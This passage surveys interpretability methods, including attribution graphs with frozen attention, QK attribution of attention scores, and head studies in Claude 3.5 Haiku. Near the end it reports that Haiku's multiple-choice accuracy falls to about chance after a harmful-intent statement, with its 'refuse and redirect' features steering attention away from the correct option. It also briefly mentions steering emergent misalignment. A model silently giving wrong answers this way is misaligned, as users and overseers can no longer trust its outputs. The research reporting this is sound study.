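The weight $V_{ij}$ is the dot product of feature j's encoder vector with the sum of feature i's decoder vectors for all layers before feature j's layer. Ordinary transcoders also use a decoder-encoder dot product, but without this sum. At a token where feature i has activation $a_i$, it contributes $a_i V_{ij}$ to the input of feature j.

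A large virtual weight doesn't always matter in practice. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a strong connection by accident even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

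They reduce the problem by taking into account how often features are active together. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{ERA} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}$$

The expectation is an average over tokens in a large body of text, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so a second version gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

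$$V_{ij}^{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Suppose that $V_{ij}$ is 0.5 and the text has 1,000 tokens. At ten of them, the source has activation 2 and the target has activation 3. At ten others, the target has activation 1 and the source is inactive. The target is inactive at the rest. The ERA is 0.5 × 20/1,000 = 0.01, and the TWERA is 0.5 × 60/40 = 0.75. Another source feature with a virtual weight of 3 would get zero on both measures if it were never active at the same token as the target.

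Both activations in these formulas come from the same token, so the ERA doesn't require aligning tokens across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an average of many attribution graphs, restricted to edges within a position.

The same restriction excludes every effect that passes through attention. If a feature is always active one token before the target, and an attention head moves its information forward, the feature could be the main cause of the target's activation and still have an ERA and a TWERA of zero. The formulas also leave out the contribution of a head that attends to its own token. In principle, one can write a virtual weight for a path through attention heads, but its effect also depends on the attention pattern, which changes from prompt to prompt.

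For the games feature, ranking by TWERA produced many more interpretable connections and kept the sensible ones from the original list. But TWERA also gives high scores to some connections with very small virtual weights, because the features are often active together. It also handles inhibition badly, because when one feature switches another off, the two are rarely active together and the product in the formula is near zero.

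### The addition study

Studying a narrow task can also reduce interference, because most irrelevant features are never active on it. Ameisen and colleagues used 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=", covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they kept only features active on at least ten of the prompts and examined the virtual weights between them, without weighting by joint activity.

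The task suits this method because much of the calculation happens at one token. Attention first brings information about both numbers to "=", where features then combine it. The researchers could completely describe how each of these features behaves on this task by showing which of the 10,000 pairs activate it.

The addition features fall into three main types. Some detect one of the numbers being added, or a property of it such as its last digit. Others act like entries in a lookup table and respond to combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. A third type represents properties of the sum, such as a last digit of 5.

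The lookup features are necessary because a feature's input, before its activation threshold, is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Writing this input as $h(x, y)$ for x + y, we have

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1+4 and 2+3, which makes both terms on the left positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, where the sum is 4 or 6. The model therefore can't compute a general feature for the sum from the separate numbers in one step.

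In the restricted graph, most of the edges made sense given the pairs that activate the features at either end. Number features connect to lookup features, which connect to sum features. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also directly promotes answers ending in 5. This reproduces, for the whole range of problems, the structure of the earlier attribution graph for 36+59, where one path calculates the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95.

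Interventions on the single prompt supported this division. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to itself for the last digit. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so the account doesn't explain every detail. The researchers tested the connections this way on one problem, but their evidence for the global graph is mainly that its edges are interpretable.

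The attribution graph for 36+59 also has edges from the two numbers to "=", which show what attention copied there. The global graph has no such edges and begins with the features already present at "=".

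## Why attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, and what that leaves out

An attribution graph can include edges between tokens because it describes a single prompt. On one prompt, every attention weight is a known number, and Ameisen and colleagues put these numbers into the graph as constants.

Holding attention patterns fixed leaves out why a head attended to one token instead of another. This loss differs from the one caused by summing over token positions, because an attribution graph keeps every position separate.

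### Building the graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on the prompt and record every head's attention pattern and the normalisation layers' denominators. They then build a local replacement model for that prompt alone. It uses the features of a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLPs and treats the recorded patterns and denominators as constants. At each layer and position, an error term makes up the difference between the features' output and the true MLP output.

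On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. It is constructed to match, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

The only nonlinear step left is in the features themselves. Each feature has an input, called its pre-activation, and is active only if this exceeds a threshold. Everything between one feature's activation and a later feature's pre-activation is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

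$$G_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec}^{s,\ell}\big)^\top J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell}\, W_{enc}^{t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and the decoder and encoder vectors are those in the formula for virtual weights. The derivatives in the matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell}$ describe how a small change to the residual stream at the source's position in layer ℓ affects the residual stream at the target's position in the target's layer.

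The triangle marks stop-gradients, which keep a quantity's value but set its derivative to zero. Ameisen and colleagues apply them to the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs. The stop-gradient on MLP outputs loses relatively little, because the graph represents influence through an MLP as paths through transcoder features, except for the part the features fail to reconstruct. The graph has no corresponding paths for influence through attention patterns, so it omits that influence.

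The matrix J is a sum over all the paths from source to target. At each layer, a path either stays at its token, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head h from token j to token i, which multiplies the vector by

$$A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h$$

If a path goes through two heads with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights multiply its contribution by 0.4. Each attention weight therefore affects the size of an edge, but it isn't a node, so it has no incoming edges.

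Because the connections are linear, a feature's pre-activation $p_t$ is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$p_t = \sum_s G_{s\to t} = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Ameisen and colleagues omit $a_s$ from this sum, but their definition of an edge includes it. The factor $a_s$ is 1 for edges from embedding and error nodes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four edges enter a "say D" feature at the last token of a prompt. "Digital" features contribute 2.5, an "in an acronym" feature 0.9, a token embedding 0.4 and an error node −0.3, for a pre-activation of 3.5. If the threshold is 0.5, the feature is active at 3.5, and the four edges account for all of it. According to the graph, removing the "Digital" features would reduce the activation to 1.0, provided no attention weight changes.

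### The term that freezing removes

That condition matters because a source token affects a head's output in two ways. Write $u_j = W_O W_V x_j$ for what the head would copy from token j. Its output at destination i is then

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, u_j$$

Now change the vector $x_k$ at an earlier token k. This changes $u_k$, the content the head can copy from that token. It also changes the attention score for token k and, through the softmax, every weight in the sum. By the product rule,

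$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_k} = \underbrace{A_{ik}\, W_O W_V}_{\text{through the value}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \le i} u_j\, \frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial x_k}}_{\text{through the attention pattern}}$$

Attribution graphs keep the first term. With the pattern frozen, the derivatives in the second term are all zero, so the term disappears.

The missing term has a fairly simple form. If the score of token k rises slightly, its own weight rises at the rate $A_{ik}(1-A_{ik})$, and the weight of each other token j falls at the rate $A_{ij}A_{ik}$. Substituting these rates gives

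$$\sum_{j \le i} u_j\, \frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial x_k} = A_{ik}\,(u_k - h_i)\,(W_Q x_i)^\top W_K$$

The last part, $(W_Q x_i)^\top W_K$, determines how much a change in $x_k$ raises or lowers the attention score. A higher score moves the head's output from its current value $h_i$ towards $u_k$. If token k supplies the same content as the head's current output, attending to it more doesn't change that output.

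For example, suppose a head copies the values 1 and 0 from two source tokens. Its output then equals its attention weight on the first token. Suppose also that a feature at the first token raises that token's attention score by 1 without changing its value.

| Weight on first token before | Weight after | Actual change in output | Change in the frozen graph | Estimate from the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
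| 0.50 | 0.73 | +0.23 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | +0.06 | 0 | +0.09 |

In the first row, the feature increases the head's output by almost half, but the graph has no edge for this.

When a feature affects both the score and the value, the frozen graph can get the sign of the feature's effect wrong. Suppose the two tokens have equal scores and the second token's value is 0. The feature at the first token adds 1 to that token's score and lowers its value from 1.5 to 1. In the frozen graph, removing the feature raises the head's output from 0.50 to 0.75. In the actual model, removing it also lowers the weight on the first token from 0.50 to 0.27, so the output falls to 0.40.

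The destination token also affects the attention pattern, because its vector supplies the query. A feature at that token might affect a head only by making it attend to a subject noun or a matching name. With attention patterns held fixed, the graph has no edge for this effect. The feature may still have edges through the residual stream or other heads, but those edges represent its other effects.

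### Full gradients and saturated attention

Marks and colleagues don't appear to hold attention patterns fixed in their feature circuits. They compute gradients by ordinary automatic differentiation. They describe stop-gradients for the SAE errors and a correction that keeps the gradients for earlier layers exact, but they don't mention freezing attention. An edge from a residual-stream feature into an attention-output feature would therefore combine what the head copies from a token with how that token changes the head's attention.

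The full gradient adds the two effects into one number, so a reader can't separate them, and they can cancel. In the last example, the derivative is −0.25 through the value and +0.25 through the pattern. The full gradient is zero, so the edge would disappear from the circuit even though the feature affects the head in two ways.

Even when the pattern term is included, its size may be wrong. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that saturated attention was one of the main reasons attribution patching misses important components. If only one key changes, softmax reduces to a sigmoid, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Its slope is A(1 − A), where A is the attention weight, so the slope is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99.

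Suppose the first token in the two-token example has a weight of 0.99, and one feature contributes 5 to its score. Removing the feature lowers the weight to 0.40, a fall of 0.59. The gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.05, about a twelfth of the true effect. The gradient also underestimates the change when a weight starts near zero and ends near one.

Nanda warned about this when he introduced attribution patching. He expects better results for gradual changes, such as an attention weight moving from 0.3 to 0.7, where the gradient predicts a rise of 0.36, reasonably close to the true 0.40. If the weight starts in the steep region and ends in a flat one, he expects the estimate to be too large. He considers overestimates less serious because a later check can remove a component that looked important, but won't recover one that the search missed.

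Saturation therefore causes the most trouble for heads that attend almost entirely to one token, which are also the heads for which the attended token matters most.

Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects in Pythia-12B. Many queries and keys with large effects ranked far too low, and many of these were ones that changed an attention weight substantially when patched. Their remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use a linear approximation only for what follows. For a query at destination i, the estimate is

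$$\hat{IE} = \sum_{j \le i} \big(A^{patch}_{ij} - A^{clean}_{ij}\big)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

The patched weights combine the query from one prompt with the keys from the other. For keys, the method replaces one key at a time and adds up the effects over all the queries that can attend to it. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the Pythia-12B comparison, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in missed components among the attention nodes. But it scores each query or key vector as a whole, so it doesn't show which features in that vector changed the attention.

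Integrated gradients also reduces the problem, because it includes slopes from the steep part of the curve. In the example where the weight falls from 0.99 to 0.40, the ten-point version estimates a fall of 0.65, and the true fall is 0.59. Marks and colleagues used this method for nodes. For edges, their formula takes derivatives only at the clean activations, so it can still greatly underestimate an edge when attention is saturated. Their accuracy check covered only nodes, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

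### A word with almost no influence

The graph for the acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", is an example of how the omission can affect a graph. It has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, "DAG". Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an "N" at the start of one, also support the answer. "National" has almost no influence on the output.

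Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" mainly affects where heads attend, which their method doesn't explain. This is plausible because the "N" is already written, so the model has to continue with the second word of the name. It could do this by matching the "N" to "National" and using that match to direct attention to the words that follow. "National" would then be essential to the answer even if the model copied none of its content.

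Alternatively, "National" may contribute little because the model can infer from the "N" alone that the first letter is done. The frozen graph would look much the same under either explanation, because it has no edge for a word that only directs attention.

A researcher could help separate the two explanations by suppressing the "National" features and checking whether the model still produces "DAG", first with attention held fixed and then with attention recomputed. If the answer changed only when attention was recomputed, that would support the attention hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues ran suppression experiments on this prompt, but not in a way that could distinguish between the two explanations.

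### Tests that also held attention fixed

In those experiments, Ameisen and colleagues reversed a group's activations, computed the resulting MLP outputs for a range of layers, held those outputs fixed, and ran the rest of the model from the last layer in the range. Every attention head kept the pattern it had on the same prompt without the intervention.

Holding attention patterns fixed during the experiment makes sense as a test of the graph, which only describes what happens under the recorded patterns. But it can't reveal effects that the graph omits by assuming fixed patterns. If suppressing "National" would otherwise have sent a head's attention to the wrong word, the experiment prevented that.

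Fixed attention also makes part of the test easy to pass. A direct edge measures the linear effect of one feature on another under the recorded pattern, and the intervention largely repeats this calculation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are almost certain to confirm direct edges. If the intervention ends at the target feature's own layer, confirmation is guaranteed. The test is more informative about effects further along. If the graph has a chain from feature A to B to C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, but C may not change as expected.

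Most of their broader measurements have the same limitation:

| What they measured | Result | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs predicts the same next token | 50% of prompts | Recomputed |
| Correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 | Apparently fixed |
| Similarity between the effects of a perturbation in the local replacement model and in the original, one layer later | Cosine similarity about 0.8, normalised error about 0.4 | Fixed in both models |

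The first result comes from the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, tested only on prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence, to exclude trivial cases. This test lets attention run normally, but it evaluates the transcoder features, not the edges of an attribution graph. It also leaves out the error terms that make the local replacement model exact on its prompt.

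The researchers ablated every feature in each graph and compared the changes in later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The correlation, averaged over 20 prompts, was 0.72. They don't say what happened to attention in this test, but they say of their perturbation experiments in general that attention was kept fixed. The correlation supports using the graph to predict effects under the observed attention pattern, but it gives little information about effects when the pattern can change.

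For the comparison in the last row, Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both the original model and the replacement. This isolates the errors from replacing the MLPs, and even those grew considerably over later layers. The effects diverged more in size than in direction, which they suspect is partly because the local replacement model doesn't recompute the normalisation denominators. If so, freezing those denominators was already causing substantial errors. The experiment can't show whether freezing attention causes errors of a similar size, because neither model could change its attention.

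Completeness scores don't reveal the problem either, because they compare influence from features with influence from error nodes, and influence through attention patterns is in neither category. A graph with no error nodes would get a perfect score even if the model's answer depended mostly on which of two tokens an attention head attended to.

### Why freeze attention at all

Freezing attention patterns makes it possible to divide a feature's activation among its causes. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, and there is no natural way to divide a product among its factors. If a score comes from one query feature and one key feature, removing either one removes the whole score, so their separate effects add up to twice the score. Assigning half the score to each feature would make the total right, but neither half would equal the effect of removing that feature.

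With frozen attention, these products and the softmax denominators become constants, and the incoming edges add up exactly to the pre-activation. Each edge can also be read as one node's contribution to another, given where the heads attended.

Freezing also lets researchers first explain what a model does given its attention patterns, and then explain the patterns. Ameisen and colleagues take this approach from the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues, which also studied the QK circuits. An attribution graph completes only the first step, which is enough for some questions.

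Holding attention patterns fixed may lose little on subject-verb agreement, because a head can attend to the same noun in both prompts of a pair and copy different information from it. Like attribution graphs, the RelP method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treats attention weights as constants, and its estimates on this task were about as good as those from integrated gradients. This suggests that freezing attention did little harm there, although RelP also holds other nonlinear steps constant, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of freezing attention.

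Whether freezing attention patterns is acceptable depends on the question as well as the prompt. For "The athlete that the managers like", a graph with frozen attention patterns can show that a head carried "singular" from "athlete" to the end of the clause, and how this made "does" more likely. It can't explain how the head came to attend to "athlete" rather than the nearer noun, "managers".

Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose case studies in which attention wasn't the crucial step, so their successes aren't representative of arbitrary prompts. They also report many cases in which holding attention fixed made the graphs "essentially useless", including induction and multiple-choice questions, where the model's main task is to find the right earlier token.

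Other researchers have kept this restriction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed, which makes the direct effects exact but excludes features' effects on attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process images and text and also freezes the nonlinear steps inside the transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text by gradually removing noise. Its graphs trace information through attention between words and parts of the image but treat the attention weights as constants. The paper describes finding the causes of those weights as a separate and harder problem.

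## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

In a frozen attribution graph, each attention weight is a given number. The weights are computed from attention scores, which are easier to decompose. Each score is bilinear in the vectors at two positions, meaning that it is linear in either vector when the other is fixed. When both vectors are sums of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution and use it to add explanations of attention to attribution graphs.

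### Multiplying out the score

Let i be the position that attends (the query side) and j the position it attends to (the key side). An SAE trained on the residual stream at the head's input writes each vector as features, a bias and an error:

$$x_i = \sum_p f_{p,i}\, v_p + b + \epsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_r f_{r,j}\, v_r + b + \epsilon_j$$

With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ expands to

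$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_p \sum_r f_{p,i}\, f_{r,j}\; v_p^\top W_{QK} v_r}_{\text{feature pairs}} + \underbrace{\sum_p f_{p,i}\, v_p^\top W_{QK} b + \sum_r f_{r,j}\, b^\top W_{QK} v_r + b^\top W_{QK} b}_{\text{terms with a bias}} + \underbrace{\epsilon_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + (x_i - \epsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}\, \epsilon_j}_{\text{terms with an error}}$$

The terms add up exactly to the score. The factor $v_p^\top W_{QK} v_r$ depends only on trained weights and measures how well two features match for this head, and the activations scale it for the prompt. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 feature pairs, so Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest. They can also add up all the pairs that share a feature, which gives a shorter list but no longer shows which features were paired.

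One of their prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku is "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Three kinds of term help the last "Mary" attend to "Sue":

- "Mary" features on the query side match "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side.
- "Name of aunt/uncle" features on the two sides match each other.
- The query-side bias matches general name features on the key side, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query is.

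The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak, so the head must check for more than one thing. If a single direction on each side determined the match, the table of pair strengths would have rank 1, and two strong matches would imply strong cross terms. Kamath and colleagues say that even these three kinds of term are a large simplification, because many other pairs contribute to the same score.

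A large term in the list doesn't always affect attention, because softmax responds only to differences between scores:

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ij'}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{ij'}}$$

Here are some invented scores for the last "Mary", with "visiting" as the only competitor to "Sue":

| Query side × key side | Score for "Sue" | Score for "visiting" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" × "token after 'Mary'" | 2.0 | 0 |
| "Name of aunt/uncle" × the same | 1.2 | 0 |
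| Bias × name features | 0.6 | 0 |
| Everything × bias | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Other error terms | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 8.0 | 4.2 |

The difference of 3.8 gives "Sue" 98 per cent of the attention. The largest term, 4.0, does not affect this result, because the key-side bias is the same at every token. Removing the first term lowers the weight to 86 per cent, and removing the first three lowers it to 50.

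QK attribution therefore explains a score but not the competition between positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including negative ones, but they have to search by hand for the terms that kept a head from attending elsewhere. (The ACC++ method of Franco and colleagues does take account of this competition.)

Position itself can also affect the score. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score becomes

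$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$$

where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the tokens. The same pair of features can then match well at a distance of one token and badly at a distance of twenty, although the features contain no information about distance. Kamath and colleagues say that the method can be extended to such models, but their account covers the standard form.

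### Finding the heads that carried an edge

Most of the attention patterns in a model's many heads do not affect a given answer. A researcher therefore has to find out which heads carried an edge in the graph before choosing which scores to explain.

In a graph of transcoder features, this is hard to compute. Suppose that two features are L attention layers apart and each layer has H heads. At every layer, information can stay at its token or pass through any one head, so there are

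$$(H+1)^L$$

routes, even before counting the tokens along the way. With 12 heads per layer, that is 13 routes for one layer and 371,293 for five. The frozen edge is the sum over all of them. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

Kamath and colleagues avoid it by placing features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in succession. They tried three ways of doing this. Two of them, multitoken transcoders (sparse replacements for attention layers) and SAEs on attention outputs, accumulated errors from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. They settled on the third, SAEs on the residual stream at each layer.

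An edge between features in adjacent layers then has three parts, which go through attention, the MLP and the residual connection. In the attention part, each head h contributes $f_{r,j}\, f_{p,i}\, (v_p^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_r)\, A^h_{ij}$ to the edge from feature r at position j to feature p at position i, as in the earlier formula for summed edges. This contribution is called the head loading. If three heads contribute 1.8, 0.3 and −0.1, the attention part is 2.0, and most of it comes from the first head. The researcher can then expand that head's score for positions i and j to see why $A^h_{ij}$ was large.

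This choice makes influence through an MLP nonlinear again, a difficulty that transcoders had removed. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting attributions may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt studied.

The method also does not turn attention into ordinary edges. The feature pairs explain the attention score of a head that carried an edge, but not how much a query-side feature changed the model's answer. That effect also depends on the softmax and on how the content of the attended token differs from what the head would otherwise have copied.

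### Induction and opposites

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the frozen graph has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features to the output "Sally". This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that token. QK attribution revealed that the heads preferentially attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. They weakened the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention scores, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. Removing the features this way stopped the induction completely, and the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

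Unlike the tests of frozen graphs, this experiment allowed attention to change, which may be why it needed so many heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one compensates. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect.

The earlier step, in which "Sally" receives the information that the token before it was "Aunt", has a simpler explanation. "First name" features on the query side match "title preceding name" features on the key side, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". This pair alone would match any title, not just the most recent one.

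The model completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (the opposite of "small" is) with "grand" ("large"). The frozen graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but these edges didn't explain how the model made the transformation. Ameisen and colleagues had suspected that some heads invert the meaning of what they copy, but couldn't tell what made such heads act on this prompt.

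The head loadings indicate that a small group of heads carries these edges. "Opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side help direct these heads' attention, and Kamath and colleagues infer that the model combines at least two mechanisms. Inhibiting the "opposite" features made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" or words with similar meanings, such as "faible" ("weak"). Inhibiting the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. This is good evidence that the request for an opposite influences where the heads attend, but one pair of words can't show whether the same heads invert other meanings.

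### Choosing an answer by its letter

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776 as (A), 1945 as (B) and 1865 as (C). Haiku answers "B". The frozen graph again had little more than a direct edge, from "B" features at the letter to the output "B". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates such a task into finding the answer and binding it to the right letter. A direct edge from the letter doesn't explain how Haiku does either part.

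The heads that carry the edge match a "correct answer" feature on the key side with both the query-side bias and a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues conclude that these heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model has to choose an option.

They tested this by weakening the "correct answer" feature across the tokens of option B, either alone or while strengthening it across option A or C. They report that the results supported the mechanism. But they couldn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The graph traces "correct answer" back to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question's mention of that event. Further back, error nodes obscure the information that arrived from other tokens.

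Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a larger, preliminary test of the same heads. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance, when a statement that the user intended to do harm came before the question.

The model still seemed to identify the right answer, because the "correct answer" feature remained more active over the correct option in about 93 per cent of cases, but the heads no longer reliably attended to that option. The researchers traced this to the negative effect of a match between "harm detection" features on the key side and a query-side feature they call "refuse and redirect". At one answer-selecting head, the match was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. Steering against "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93 per cent, even when applied only on the query side of some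 middle-layer heads.

The key side is less clear. Harm features can move attention away from the correct option only if their negative effect is stronger there than at the wrong one. Strengthening "harm detection" over the wrong option restored accuracy to 81 per cent. But weakening it over the correct option didn't consistently help, and the error terms interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers haven't explained.

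Intervening on attention scores may be useful for controlling models as well as explaining them. *Feature-Resolved Attention*, by Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues, also divides attention into contributions from features. It studies models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general. Intervening on the QK side gave close to 40 per cent more control over this misalignment than conventional steering.

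### Yellow bananas and red ones

In the banana example, the missing information was which heads carried an edge. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?". It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No".

The graph for "yellow" leads back from "Yes" to a "plausible properties of things" feature, and the graph for "red" leads back from "No" to a "discordant statements" feature. Both features receive strong input from "banana". Their inputs differ somewhat, but the differences don't explain why one prompt activates "plausible properties" and the other "discordant statements".

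The head loadings show that different heads carry the edges. In the "yellow" prompt, the edges pass through what the researchers call concordance heads, and in the "red" prompt, through discordance heads. Both kinds compare the colour on the query side with "banana" on the key side, with opposite preferences:

| Feature pair | Effect on concordance heads' scores | Effect on discordance heads' scores |
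|---|---|---|
| yellow × banana | Positive | Negative |
| red × banana | Negative | Positive |

Each kind of head also writes something different when it attends to "banana". Concordance heads convert features of the noun into "plausible properties", and discordance heads convert them into "discordant statements". A frozen edge that sums over the heads does not show this difference.

In the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature on only the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either type could also change the answer, but turning "No" into "Yes" took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No". The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each respond to a different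 aspect of a statement, while one sign of a mismatch may be enough for the model to answer "No".

The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads seem to check sums. In "18+5=23", a query-side feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 matches the "5", and the model answers "Yes". With "18+6=23", the signs are reversed. Again, they found no clear evidence that the model first calculated the sum.

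### The same heads on other text

These cases come from the researchers' first attempts with the method, on prompts they selected. A head that compares colours with fruit in one prompt may do something else in most texts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tool that shows where a head attends across a large dataset and computes feature pairs for any two tokens. They used it to study several heads in Haiku.

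One head completes rhyming lines. From "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break. An ordinary induction head copies in the same way but matches identical words instead of similar sounds, so the two differ only in their QK circuits. A graph with frozen attention would show the copying in both cases but not the matching of sounds.

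Luger and colleagues found that another head, already known to measure the width of a line of text, also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". The head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. This limit is not apparent from the feature pairs for individual years, which simply match "1" with the three digits that follow and so suggest that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. A correct explanation of one attention score may therefore give the wrong rule for other scores.

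The answer-selecting head does more than answer multiple-choice questions. In other texts, it attends to content that earlier layers have marked as relevant, such as the correct sentiment label for a text, and copies it. The features in these matches differ from task to task and are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description of it precise enough to test.

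This is relevant to an objection to the "correct answer" account. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a model can't mark an option as correct if the question comes after it. The post tests Llama 3 models with the question before the options and after them. The 70B model answered 98.6 per cent of easy science questions correctly when the question came first and 91.8 per cent when it came last. In three combinations of model and task, nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders.

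The objection shows that "correct answer" features at the options can't be the only mechanism, but its author accepts that models may still use them when the question comes first. The same head could match "correct answer" in one order and something else in the other, just as the head in Haiku matches different features for different tasks. QK attributions for both orders could distinguish these possibilities, which a list of heads can't do.

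Luger and colleagues only partly understood a fourth head, which attends mainly between places. To test one hypothesis, they wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one of them is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The cosine similarities fit this result. Countries and their own cities have an average similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, but the head's weights turn this into −0.47 between the country's query and the cities' keys. For cities in other countries, the similarity is close to zero.

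The rule was harder to see in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended to the word "a", where an earlier head had copied Zambia features from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But with 51 other African countries the median weight was 0.27, so the mismatch explains only part of the original weight.

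Luger and colleagues studied one query and one key at a time, as Kamath and colleagues had. They note that a head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. Their method would not reveal this.

### Directions found by contrast

A list of feature pairs depends on the dictionary that supplies the features. Anything the SAE misses ends up in the error terms, and if a head compares a property that has many dimensions, the match may be split over many pairs. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid using a dictionary by starting from a property the researcher specifies.

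For each query vector q, they collect keys $k^+$ that match it in that property and keys $k^-$ that don't, with everything else as similar as possible. They then compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^\top\big]$$

What the two sets of keys share cancels, so the difference contains only the relation between query and key that depends on the property. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and sorts the pairs by size. The estimated number of dimensions is the number of pairs needed to capture 99 per cent of the matrix's squared size.

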